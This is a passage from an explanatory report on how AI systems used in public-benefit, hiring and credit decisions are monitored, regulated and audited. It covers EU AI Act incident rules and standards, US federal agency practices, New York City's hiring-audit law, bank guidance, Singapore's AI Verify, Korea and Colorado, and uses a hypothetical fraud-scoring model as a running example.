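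The limits must stay the same across updates. If the plan only required each version's sensitivity to be within 2 percentage points of the previous version's, five updates could lower it from 70% to 60% without breaking the rule.

### Monitoring and incident reports in the EU

Providers of high-risk systems must set up a monitoring system proportionate to the risk. Under the text in RGPD's *Article 72*, they must actively collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, including data from deployers. The software company therefore depends on the agency, because only the agency knows how the investigations ended. Their contract should specify which results the agency sends and how often.

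The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation. In the 2026 amendments, the European Union dropped the idea of a compulsory template for the plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

Providers must also report serious incidents. As DLA Piper (2025) summarises the definition, these are incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to:

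- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires a provider to report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused, or probably caused, the incident, and no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete. The provider must then investigate and correct the problem, but must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The market surveillance authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

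These rules suit sudden failures better than statistical ones. According to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*, the Commission's 2025 draft guidance lists misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as examples of a malfunction. But a single needless investigation looks like bad luck. Discrimination against group B would appear only when someone compared the groups, and an agency that never compares them may never become aware of an incident. DLA Piper notes that industry has criticised many of the definition's terms as vague.

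The 2026 amendments postponed the requirements for high-risk systems but not the chapter on monitoring and incidents. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems* concludes that these duties have applied since 2 August 2026 to AI covered by certain EU product-safety laws. It is less clear when they apply to a benefits model, because the rule that classifies it as high-risk takes effect only in December 2027.

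### When to retest, suspend or withdraw

American agencies must monitor high-impact systems for changes in the system, its data and its context of use. Vought defines a "significant modification" as a change that makes earlier evaluations, training or documents misleading. This is a sensible trigger for retesting because it covers changes outside the software, such as using the benefits model for housing claims. An agency must safely stop using a system if the system does not comply with the minimum safeguards or if the agency cannot reduce the risks properly.

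In the EU, a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend it and inform the provider and the authority. The provider must correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules. National authorities can order a withdrawal, and the AI Office has the same power over the systems it supervises, including those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model.

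None of these rules contains a number, so the agency has to set its own triggers before release. For the benefits model, they could be:

| Trigger | Response | Who orders it |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version, form or benefit rule | Retest before the change takes effect | Head of testing |
| Precision or the number of flags outside its limits | Find the cause within two weeks and retest | Head of testing |
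| False-positive rate above 5%, overall or in any group, or sensitivity below 60% | Suspend the model | A named official outside the fraud department |
| A repaired model fails again, or no repair is ready after three months | Withdraw the model | Head of the agency |

The official who can suspend the model should not have a target for recovering overpayments, and should not need the vendor's agreement to suspend it. In Amsterdam, the people running the pilot wanted to continue, but an official who answered to the city council stopped it. The person monitoring the model needs to be able to report directly to that official, because a project manager may be tempted to wait for another month of data.

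The agency can suspend the model only if its caseworkers still know how to select applications without it and have a tested procedure for doing so. The agency should also measure that procedure's errors, since Amsterdam's caseworkers had biases of their own.

After switching off the model, the agency should help the people it has already flagged by releasing their delayed payments, reviewing open investigations and reopening refusals that relied on the faulty scores. It can find those people only if it has kept a record of each score, the model version that produced it and the decision that followed.

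## How regulators turn evaluation methods into duties

The benefits agency could voluntarily adopt every limit and trigger described so far, but many agencies and vendors will do so only if a regulator can demand it. The effect of these methods therefore depends on what the rules require, who checks, and what happens to those who fail.

Governments use requirements, guidance and testing tools to set out how AI systems should be evaluated. New York City prescribes one calculation for hiring tools. The EU requires documented processes and leaves the details to technical standards. In the US, memorandum M-25-21 requires federal agencies to follow minimum practices and stop using systems that fall short. Makers of medical devices often need approval before they can sell them. US bank supervisors publish guidance on models. Singapore offers companies a free testing toolkit called AI Verify.

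| Form of rule | Subject of the check | Who checks | When | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed metric (New York City) | Impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity | An independent auditor, then the city | Every year | Up to $1,500 per violation per day for not auditing, publishing or notifying, but nothing for a bad ratio |
| Documented processes (EU) | Risk management, data, records, oversight, accuracy, quality management | The provider or an outside body, then market surveillance authorities | Before sale and during use | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover; withdrawal from the market |
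| Minimum practices (M-25-21) | Seven practices | The agency itself, which reports to the budget office | Before and during use | The agency must stop using the system |
| Prior approval (medical devices) | Evidence that the device is safe and works | A regulator or an authorised body | Before sale | No sale |
| Supervisory guidance (American banks) | Development, validation, monitoring and governance of models | The bank, with examiners looking on | At times the bank chooses | None for departing from the guidance |
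| Voluntary testing (AI Verify) | Test results and answers about procedures | The company itself | Whenever it likes | None |

### New York City's fixed metric

Local Law 144 prescribes the impact ratio, so an inspector can find many faults in a published audit just by reading it, such as a missing group or a ratio above 1. Even so, the city found very few such faults.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the review, which covered July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection waited for complaints, but 75% of the state auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline never reached it. The Comptroller's staff identified at least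 17 potential problems in 32 published bias audits in which the department had identified only one. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

Some of the 17 potential violations may have innocent explanations. The Comptroller could make this comparison only because the rule is specific. If the law had required "appropriate" fairness testing, the department could have defended finding only one as a difference of opinion.

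The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department struggled most to identify violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. The null compliance problem thus affects the regulator as well.

A violation that lasted a year could lead to over $500,000 in fines. But an employer that thinks it has a 1% chance of being caught would expect to pay about $5,000, which may be less than the price of an audit.

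The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It will route complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. Demonstrations seem the most useful, because an inspector who watches a recruiter at work can see how much weight the recruiter gives the score, which published ratios don't show. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

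### How a European standard acquires legal force

The AI Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms. Accuracy must be "appropriate", for example, so the benefits company cannot tell from the Act whether a false-positive rate of 6.8% is acceptable or how to measure it. Harmonised standards fill in some of the detail, and they acquire legal force in four steps:

1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a standard that covers a legal requirement.
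2. Committees of experts draft the standard and agree on it by consensus.
3. The Commission assesses the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. A provider that follows the standard can then claim a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must assume the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it does not.

The presumption shifts the burden of proof from the company to the authority, which must show that the company departed from the standard or that the system breaks the law anyway. Standards remain voluntary, but a company that uses another testing method must persuade the authority from scratch that its method is good enough.

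EN 18286:2026, on quality management, was the first standard to complete these steps. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision. Article 17 of the AI Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, which is the set of procedures and responsibilities an organisation uses to design, test, document and maintain its products.

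EN 18286 is mainly a basis for process checks. An inspector using it could ask the benefits company for its release procedure, the name of the person who approves new versions, and proof that this person approved the latest one. The company could produce all three even though its model wrongly flags 12% of group B's correct applications.

Those checks are still worth having. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits the consumer organisation ANEC, which helped to draft the standard, with pressing for clear requirements that protect consumers. The argument for the standard is that it translates legal requirements into practical processes that someone can verify. A company with no record of which version it released will also struggle to find and repair a fault. But CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* goes too far in claiming that the standard "changes everything".

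It is unclear how much legal protection a provider gains from EN 18286 alone. In its request for standards, the European Commission describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, which deal with risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Quality management, the subject of EN 18286, is in Article 17. CEN-CENELEC presents the standard as a clearer route to showing conformity with that article, but a provider would be unwise to treat compliance with it as evidence of a model's accuracy.

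### The standards still missing

The Commission's original request, in May 2023, covered ten subjects: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. European Parliament Research reports that CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. By October 2026 only the quality management standard, which covers how a provider organises its work, was out. Providers therefore have no official method for measuring accuracy or checking whether overseers can catch mistakes, the subjects that matter most to someone wrongly flagged.

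Part of the delay is probably because the task is difficult. A standards committee can limit how hot a kettle's handle gets because kettles of the same design behave in much the same way. But an acceptable error rate for a benefits model depends on what the agency does when the model flags someone, and the same model can perform very differently on another city's claimants. Experts from dozens of countries and companies have to agree on a method that accounts for these differences.

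The process also has a legitimacy problem, because committees outside the legislature write documents with legal effect. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency in how these committees develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission had proposed its own reforms in October, which aim for faster work and more representation for smaller companies, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Those aims may conflict, since consensus usually takes longer with more participants.

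### Why the EU moved its deadlines

The late standards are one reason the high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set these dates:

| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as benefits, hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
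| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines. Besides the missing standards, the legislators blamed late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities and conformity assessment procedures. They concluded that enforcing the rules on time would have raised companies' costs too much.

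The best argument for the delay is that a company forced to comply in August 2026 might have paid for tests that a later standard made obsolete, with no national authority ready to answer its questions. But waiting leaves other people at risk. At the example's rate of 3,900 needless investigations a year, about 5,200 would happen during the 16-month delay. The rules would not have prevented all of these, but the company would have had to show how it controlled the risk. The new dates are fixed, so the requirements will apply even if some standards are still missing in December 2027.

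If a provider has lawfully sold or put into service one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements. A significant change to the design ends this exemption. The benefits company could therefore install its model at one agency in November 2027 and sell it unchanged to others in 2028. It would also have a reason to avoid major improvements, because a redesign that reduced false positives for group B might trigger the full set of duties. For systems intended for public authorities, the Act as adopted in 2024 requires compliance by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

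The European Parliament and Council also lightened some duties permanently. Small and medium-sized companies can now use a simplified form of quality management previously open only to the smallest. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any person reaches a particular level. An agency could meet this duty by offering a course, even if caseworkers left it no better at spotting mistaken flags.

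### Seven practices and a duty to stop

American federal agencies have had no such postponement. Vought gave them 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document seven minimum practices for every high-impact system:

1. testing before use, under conditions that reflect expected real-world results;
2. an impact assessment;
3. monitoring for poor performance and harm;
4. training and assessment of the people who operate the system;
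5. human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
6. human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
7. a way for users and the public to give feedback, which the agency must use in its decisions.

The first and third require measuring the system itself. An agency could satisfy much of the rest with documents, though the seventh can still reveal faults that tests miss. If the benefits agency gave claimants and caseworkers a simple form for reporting problems, twenty complaints about irregular wages might point to the cause of group B's false positives sooner than the monthly charts would.

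An agency must safely stop using a system that does not meet the minimum practices, unless a waiver or the exemption for pilots applies. Losing the system is a severe penalty, but the agency itself decides whether it has complied. The practices do not apply to the intelligence agencies, and the memorandum excludes AI used as part of national security systems. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant could not rely on it alone to challenge an agency that had skipped a test. The main outside checks are therefore the budget office and the readers of the published inventories.

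### What federal agencies had done by the deadline

FedScoop, a news outlet that covers government technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared their answers with the inventories. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports mixed results as of April 2026, though some agencies may have caught up since.

| Agency | Position soon after the deadline |
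|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the nine compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses; retired four uses or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Said that its one high-impact use, which removes personal details from text, met every requirement |
| NASA | Said that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards; its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review |
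| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use as not high-impact; had not met all the requirements for another |
| Energy | Reclassified two uses as not high-impact; waived the independent review for a third |
| General Services Administration | Had ended no uses for non-compliance; its inventory did not sort uses by risk |
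| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Had posted no updated inventory and did not respond |

The duty to stop seems to have had some effect. Veterans Affairs withdrew or held back four uses, and the Department of Labor said it had paused or ended any use that did not meet the standards. Completed fields are weaker evidence. Some of the Veterans Affairs systems help review colonoscopy results and breast exams, and a patient cannot learn from a field marked complete how many abnormal results the software misses.

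Read literally, the memorandum required NASA to stop using a system that lacked a completed independent review unless a waiver or pilot exemption applied. NASA instead said that the proper guardrails were in place. Outsiders could spot the contradiction because the inventory has a separate field for each practice, rather than a single box for overall compliance.

Reclassification is harder to judge. The two uses that the Energy Department reclassified were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Staff may well use it without making it a principal basis for any serious decision, so the new label could be correct. But the change also removed all seven duties, which gives an agency that finds a requirement difficult a reason to reclassify. The department's waiver covered a document search tool at Los Alamos that did not need one, because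 the inventory classed the tool as not high-impact.

Five agencies provided almost nothing to check. One was the Department of Homeland Security, whose officers use a high-impact app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and match their faces against a database. The department had been working at reduced capacity for more than 50 days because of a partial government shutdown. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, did not accept this as an excuse because everyone had known about the deadline. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, noted that agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024 under the previous administration's memorandum.

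### Approval before sale

A regulator that approves products before they are sold does not have to find violations afterwards. The manufacturer of a medical device, for example, must satisfy the regulator with evidence before selling it. In the United States, the FDA reviews most devices that carry more than low risk. Many take a shorter route, in which the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

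Under this form, a manufacturer that lacks evidence loses sales while it gathers more. In New York and in the federal agencies, missing evidence mostly harms the people the system affects. The disadvantages of this form are delay and the need for a regulator with enough specialists to read every application.

Approval also applies to a product and a stated use, not to each place that uses it. The newer Epic sepsis model needed very different cut-offs at different hospitals, so no single approval could have set the right cut-off for all of them. If a national regulator approved the benefits model, each agency would still have to test it on the applications it receives.

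In the EU, AI in medical devices falls under both device law and the AI Act, and manufacturers complained of doing the same work twice. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where product law already gives equal or better protection, so that the matching duties in the AI Act no longer have to apply. The amendments forbid reducing the overall level of protection. The Commission will need to compare the two laws carefully, because device law was written with physical injury in mind, while the AI Act also covers discrimination.

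### Guidance for banks

For fifteen years, American banks followed supervisory guidance on model risk, the risk of losses or bad decisions from faulty or misused models. Specialists usually called it SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve's letter of April 2011. The three federal bank regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) explains. They also withdrew their 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. Many descriptions of AI regulation still cite SR 11-7 as current.

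The replacement, described in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps the main methods. A bank should validate a model by checking that its design makes sense for the purpose (conceptual soundness) and by comparing its predictions with what happened (outcomes analysis). For a credit model, a validator might ask why the inputs include a borrower's postcode, then check whether about 5% of the loans the model rated at a 5% risk of default did default. The guidance also says that banks should validate models from outside vendors.

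But the regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, although the regulators plan to ask the public about banks' use of both. A lender that uses a language model to assess loan applications therefore has to look elsewhere for advice on validating it.

The guidance is also explicitly unenforceable. The OCC, which supervises national banks, says that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) instead rules out criticism for non-compliance "alone", which leaves room for examiners to object if a badly validated model causes losses or breaks another rule.

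The OCC takes this approach because, in its view, a practice that works for one bank may be useless for another with different risks. Experience with the old guidance gives this argument some support. In 2025 the OCC had to state that the guidance did not require small community banks to validate their models every year, which suggests that some bankers or examiners were treating a recommendation as a rule.

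### Voluntary testing in Singapore

Singapore's government launched AI Verify, a testing toolkit, as a pilot in 2022 and made the software open source a year later. A company runs the toolkit on its own system. The software measures fairness, robustness and how much each input affects the output, and the company answers questions about its procedures under 11 principles, such as transparency and accountability. The company then gets a report, which it may share with customers or keep to itself. The toolkit has no pass mark, and the government does not certify that a tested system is free of risk or bias.

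The original toolkit suits models that sort or score cases from structured data, so it would fit the benefits model well. The company could load its 10,000 test applications with their correct answers and get error rates for groups A and B without sending anyone's data to a regulator. A buyer could also compare five vendors more easily by asking each for the same report than by reading their brochures.

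A weakness of voluntary schemes is that vendors can withhold unfavorable reports, such as one showing a false-positive rate of 12% for one group. Buyers can prevent this by making the report a condition of the contract, which is probably the best use of a voluntary scheme. Applicants for benefits cannot require the report in this way because they do not choose the vendor.

### Korea's duties and grace period

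South Korea has binding duties but is postponing most of the enforcement. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the US International Trade Administration's guidance for exporters, lists what businesses with high-impact AI must prepare: a risk management plan, explanations, user safeguards, human oversight, documentation and records. They must also tell users in advance that a product or service uses such AI. The Act requires these businesses only to make an effort to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment.

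The Ministry of Science and ICT will generally not open investigations or impose fines during a grace period of at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human-rights violations. It has issued guidelines on identifying high-impact AI, the duties of businesses and impact assessments, and it runs a help desk.

Like the EU's incident rules, the exception would cover a dramatic failure but probably not thousands of late payments. The ministry is unlikely to add those up if it is not investigating. Even after the grace period, the highest fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and a business without a proper risk management plan would normally get an order to fix this before any fine.

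A company with no office in Korea may have to appoint a local representative if its annual revenue reached 1 trillion won (about $662 million), its AI services revenue reached 10 billion won (about $6.6 million), or its service has at least a million daily users in Korea. A small foreign company that sold a fraud model to one public body might meet none of these conditions, even though its model could affect every claimant.

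### Colorado drops impact assessments

In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI. The law would have required risk management programmes and impact assessments, but it never took effect. Morrison Foerster (2026) reported that Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before the original was due to start on 30 June.

Industry had lobbied hard against the original Colorado AI Act, and Governor Polis had called it complex when he signed it. xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued to block it. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) adds two outside influences on the repeal: the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's agreement to delay its own rules.

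Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) sets out the new duties, due to apply from 1 January 2027 unless a court grants xAI an injunction. They concern automated tools that "materially influence" decisions on education, jobs, lending, insurance, health care, government services and public benefits:

- Developers must give deployers documentation on intended uses, categories of training data, and known limitations and risks.
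- Deployers must tell people that they use such a tool and, within 30 days of an adverse outcome, explain the decision and the tool's role in it.
- A person with an adverse outcome may ask to correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human reconsider the decision.

The definition of human review is unusually demanding. It requires a reviewer with the authority to change the decision, the training to do so, and enough information about the tool. The reviewer must also look at the primary evidence rather than simply defer to the tool's output. An agency could use planted files, as described earlier, to test whether reviewers do this.

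The rest of the law depends on individuals noticing mistakes and asking for a review, so it has the same gaps as an appeals process. The duty to disclose known limitations also gives developers little reason to look for unknown ones, because a company that has never compared groups A and B knows of no difference between them to disclose.

A state could require both a notice and an impact assessment. The new law's supporters can argue that every applicant receives a notice, while an assessment may go unread, which is a fair point about badly written assessments. The law may not cover the benefits model at all, because its definition of a consequential decision excludes certain fraud prevention tools.

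Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a business 60 days to correct any violation that can be corrected, unless the business broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

### Fixed metrics or flexible processes?

The case for a fixed metric is that two people who check the same system should get the same answer. Regulators can compare vendors, the public can read the results, and a company cannot choose whichever measure makes its system look best. The check also takes little work, which matters to an authority with few staff. A specific rule also makes it possible to measure how well the regulator is doing, as the Comptroller's comparison of one problem with 17 shows.

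The case for flexible processes is that no single measure suits every system. Needless investigations are the main harm from the benefits model, but missed cases matter more in sepsis, and different measures of fairness can conflict. A legislature that writes one measure into law chooses for all users and may choose badly. New York, for example, uses the median score, which can hide a large gap at the employer's real cut-off. A process rule lets the people who know the system choose a suitable measure and change it without waiting for a new law.

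Fixed metrics are also easier to manipulate than they look. Suppose a law capped the false-positive rate of benefits models at 5%. The company's model, at 6.8%, would fail. But if the company added 4,000 simple renewal applications to the test, none with an error and none flagged, the rate would be

650 / (9,500 + 4,000) = 4.8%

The model would pass unchanged, and the same 650 people would still face needless investigations. To prevent this, the law would also have to specify how to choose the cases, who establishes the correct answers and which cut-off applies. That much detail would make the law resemble a technical standard, with the same delays.

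When process rules let providers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, an inspector can check whether a company followed its plan but has little basis for objecting to a lenient one. The company could define a 15% false-positive rate as acceptable, document the decision fully and comply.

It would be better for regulators to fix the measurements and let deployers set the limits. Every deployer of a benefits model would have to publish the model's sensitivity, false-positive rate and precision, overall and by group, on a random sample of its own applications, with the raw counts. It would also have to publish its limits before the test. The deployer could still set a limit that fits the harm, but it would have to defend a limit of 15% in public. This would not work everywhere, since some systems have no ground truth to measure against. For those, a process check may be the best available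 option.

### Requirements or recommendations?

Those who prefer recommendations argue that nobody yet knows the best way to test many AI systems, so binding rules risk forcing everyone to use a poor method. Compliance also costs small companies relatively more. Fear of lawsuits and penalties can discourage honesty, which may be why the New York employers that paid for an audit kept it private. A company that tests voluntarily and confidentially has less to fear from a bad result, so it may test more thoroughly.

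Those who prefer requirements reply that the vendors with the worst systems have the least reason to volunteer for testing. People screened by a model for benefits, jobs or loans usually can't punish a bad vendor by going elsewhere, because they rarely know which model was used or have any choice in it. A requirement also protects careful companies from being undercut by rivals that skip the tests.

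Making a rule binding does not achieve much by itself. Few employers in the Cornell sample had posted the audit that Local Law 144 requires, although some of the others may have had no duty to. Orrick reports that banks and their service providers relied heavily on the old bank guidance, even though it was not formally binding. One likely reason is that bank examiners visit regularly and ask to see the models, whereas New York's regulator waited for telephone calls, most of which did not reach it. The comparison is rough, since banks also lose money when their models are wrong, while an employer may never notice that it rejected good applicants.

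If regular inspection matters as much as that comparison suggests, then when the bank regulators gave up the document in April 2026, they also weakened an important incentive for banks to validate their models. Examiners can still look at a bank's models, but a bank that neglects validation now knows that departing from the guidance will not by itself bring criticism.

Regulators can also design requirements to reduce the fear of bad results. A regulator could fine the benefits agency for never having measured group B's false-positive rate, or for hiding it, but allow a fixed period to repair a gap that the agency finds and reports. Colorado's 60-day correction period is similar, but Colorado removed the duty to look for such gaps.

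## Carrying out an outside audit

An agency that wants independent evidence about a model can hire an auditor, and for some systems EU law requires the provider to bring in an outside body. For the benefits model, the auditor would work through seven steps:

1. agree on the exact claim to check;
2. establish independence from the company and the agency;
3. negotiate access to the system, the documents and the staff;
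4. examine the documents;
5. rerun the company's tests or design new ones;
6. sample the agency's records to see whether the tested model is the one in use;
7. report the result and what the audit left out.

How much the auditor can check depends on what records the company and the agency have kept. If the agency never stored the model's scores, for example, no auditor can carry out the sixth step. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define auditability as a system's capacity to be independently assessed. They note that developers who work on several projects at once often treat documentation as slow and optional.

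### When EU law requires an outside body

The company could sell its benefits model in the EU without an outside audit. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers do their own assessments of most systems whose uses are listed in Annex III.

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Benefits, credit, hiring, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, migration, justice | The provider |
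| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometrics | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product names |

The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.43* describes the conditions for biometric systems. Most of the standards are still in development, so a provider of such a system would currently need a notified body. If the police, immigration or asylum authorities or an EU institution will use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

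Verma and colleagues say notified bodies are also responsible for evaluating welfare and hiring systems, but Article 43 contradicts this. The compliance guide *EU AI Act conformity assessment* says that in a self-assessment, the provider verifies that it has a quality management system and technical documentation, and that its design, development and monitoring plan match that documentation. Nobody outside the company has to repeat the provider's tests before the system is sold.

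In the 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council settled a dispute about extra assessments for regulated products by clarifying that a manufacturer does not need an outside body merely because its product contains high-risk AI. But if product law lets manufacturers who follow harmonised standards assess their own products, they may do so only if they have also followed standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

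A notified body can examine much more than a self-assessing provider has to. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and it gets full access to the training, validation and test data where its task requires it. It can require the provider to supply more evidence or run more tests. If the provider's tests are unsatisfactory, the notified body must run adequate tests itself. It can also enter the premises where the provider develops and tests the system, and it carries out periodic audits.

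The main practical argument for self-assessment is that there may be too few outside bodies. In November 2025 Hanane Taidi, who heads an association of companies that assess compliance, told Euronews (2025) that many EU countries had missed the August deadline for naming their authorities, and that assessment bodies could not be notified until then. The 2026 amendments let bodies already notified under product law assess the AI in those products if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Adding every hiring tool and benefits model to their work would probably have caused long queues. Self-assessment avoids that risk, but a benefits agency that wants an outside audit has to commission its own.

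### Fixing the claim

Suppose the company advertises its model as "accurate and fair". An auditor cannot check that, so the auditor, the company and the agency first agree on a narrower claim: "From January to June, version 3.2 of the model, at the higher cut-off score, flagged no more than 5% of this agency's applications that had no serious error, overall and in groups A and B."

Without the version number, the company could submit a newer model for testing than the one the agency uses. Without the reference to this agency, it could rely on another city's data. As with the agency's limits, the parties should agree on the wording before anyone sees the results.

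*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion that comes from treating a part as if it were the whole. Its proposal concerns audits of companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI, but the mistake is just as easy to make with a benefits model. An auditor might test a copy of the model that the company set up for the audit, and assume that the agency's own installation has the same cut-off, form and surrounding software.

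The auditor should also disclose any financial ties to the company or the agency, any earlier work for either, and any staff who used to work for them. An auditor who helped build the model, for example, would be checking their own work.

### Access levels

Auditors call access to a system's outputs alone black-box access. White-box access includes the model's internal parameters, which are the numbers that determine its scores, and gray-box access is anything in between. For the benefits model, each further kind of access allows a new check:

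| What the auditor may examine | One thing this allows |
|---|---|
| Outputs | Submit the agency's own files and count the mistakes |
| Documents and records | Discover that the company left badly scanned files out of its test |
| Code and data | See that the software replaces a blank answer with a zero |
| Internal parameters | Run a sealed copy without the company's help and see how much irregular income raises the score |

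Companies resist deeper access because it exposes trade secrets, and EU law gives them considerable protection. A notified body may see the model and its parameters only after a reasoned request, and only once all other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient. Checking the parameters last makes sense for a huge language model, because they are hard to interpret. For a small scoring model with a few dozen inputs, inspecting the parameters may be the quickest way to find a fault, so an agency that buys one should secure access to them in the contract.

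American agencies often have only black-box access to a system. In that case, Vought requires a fallback, such as querying the system or sending test data to the vendor. The vendor could cheat by using a better version of the system or having staff correct the scores.

An agency can make it harder for a vendor to test a different system from the one the agency uses. It sends the files without the correct answers and mixes in 200 that the live system scored last month, without telling the vendor which ones they are. If the new scores for those 200 files differ from the logged ones, either the vendor tested a different system or something has changed since last month.

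### Process checks outnumber tests

Once access is settled, the auditor needs a list of things to check. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) provides one, based on the Act, technical standards, audit manuals and research. It groups the Act's obligations under eleven requirements and lists 66 activities, of which 53 are process checks (labelled "controls") and 13 are tests.

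| Requirement | Process checks | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 7 | 0 |
| Technical robustness and safety | 2 | 5 |
| Privacy and data governance | 8 | 1 |
| Transparency | 6 | 2 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 3 | 2 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 2 | 1 |
| Accountability | 5 | 0 |
| Quality management | 4 | 0 |
| Risk management | 8 | 1 |
| Technical documentation | 4 | 1 |
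| Record-keeping | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 53 | 13 |

The lack of tests matters most for human oversight. The seven process checks include confirming that an operator can take control, that users can switch off AI functions and that logs are tamper-evident. An agency could pass all seven even if its caseworkers approved every mistaken flag, a failure that the planted files described earlier would reveal.

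An auditor could devise tests for the other three requirements that have none. For accountability, the auditor could submit a trial complaint and time the reply. For quality management, the auditor could pick a past fault at random and follow it from the first report to the repair. For record-keeping, the auditor could ask for the complete files on 30 randomly chosen decisions and count how many the agency can produce.

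The 13 tests are also weaker than the label suggests, because about half of them, as worded, only require the auditor to confirm that someone else has tested something. For example, one of the two fairness tests is to verify that fairness metrics "are applied across protected groups". The company could pass by measuring group B's false-positive rate at 12.1% and doing nothing about it.

Simply counting activities treats them all as equally important, although one good accuracy test can reveal more than ten documents. Buscemi and colleagues do not present the list as exhaustive or binding, and they expect it to change as standards appear. They have applied it at the Swedish manufacturer Scania to an AI system that detects cyberattacks on vehicles. That work, which was still under way, illustrates how to use the list but does not show that it uncovers faults other audits would miss.

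### A safety case and how to attack it

Documents are easier to audit if the company has arranged them as an argument. One form is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The practice comes from safety-critical engineering.

A short safety case for the benefits model could begin with this main claim: "At the higher cut-off score, the agency can use the model within its limits on mistaken flags and harm to households." The company supports it with five narrower claims.

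| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model wrongly flags at most 5% of applications without a serious error | It flagged 390 of 9,500 in the test, or 4.1% |
| It treats groups A and B acceptably | The impact ratio is 0.96, well above 0.8 |
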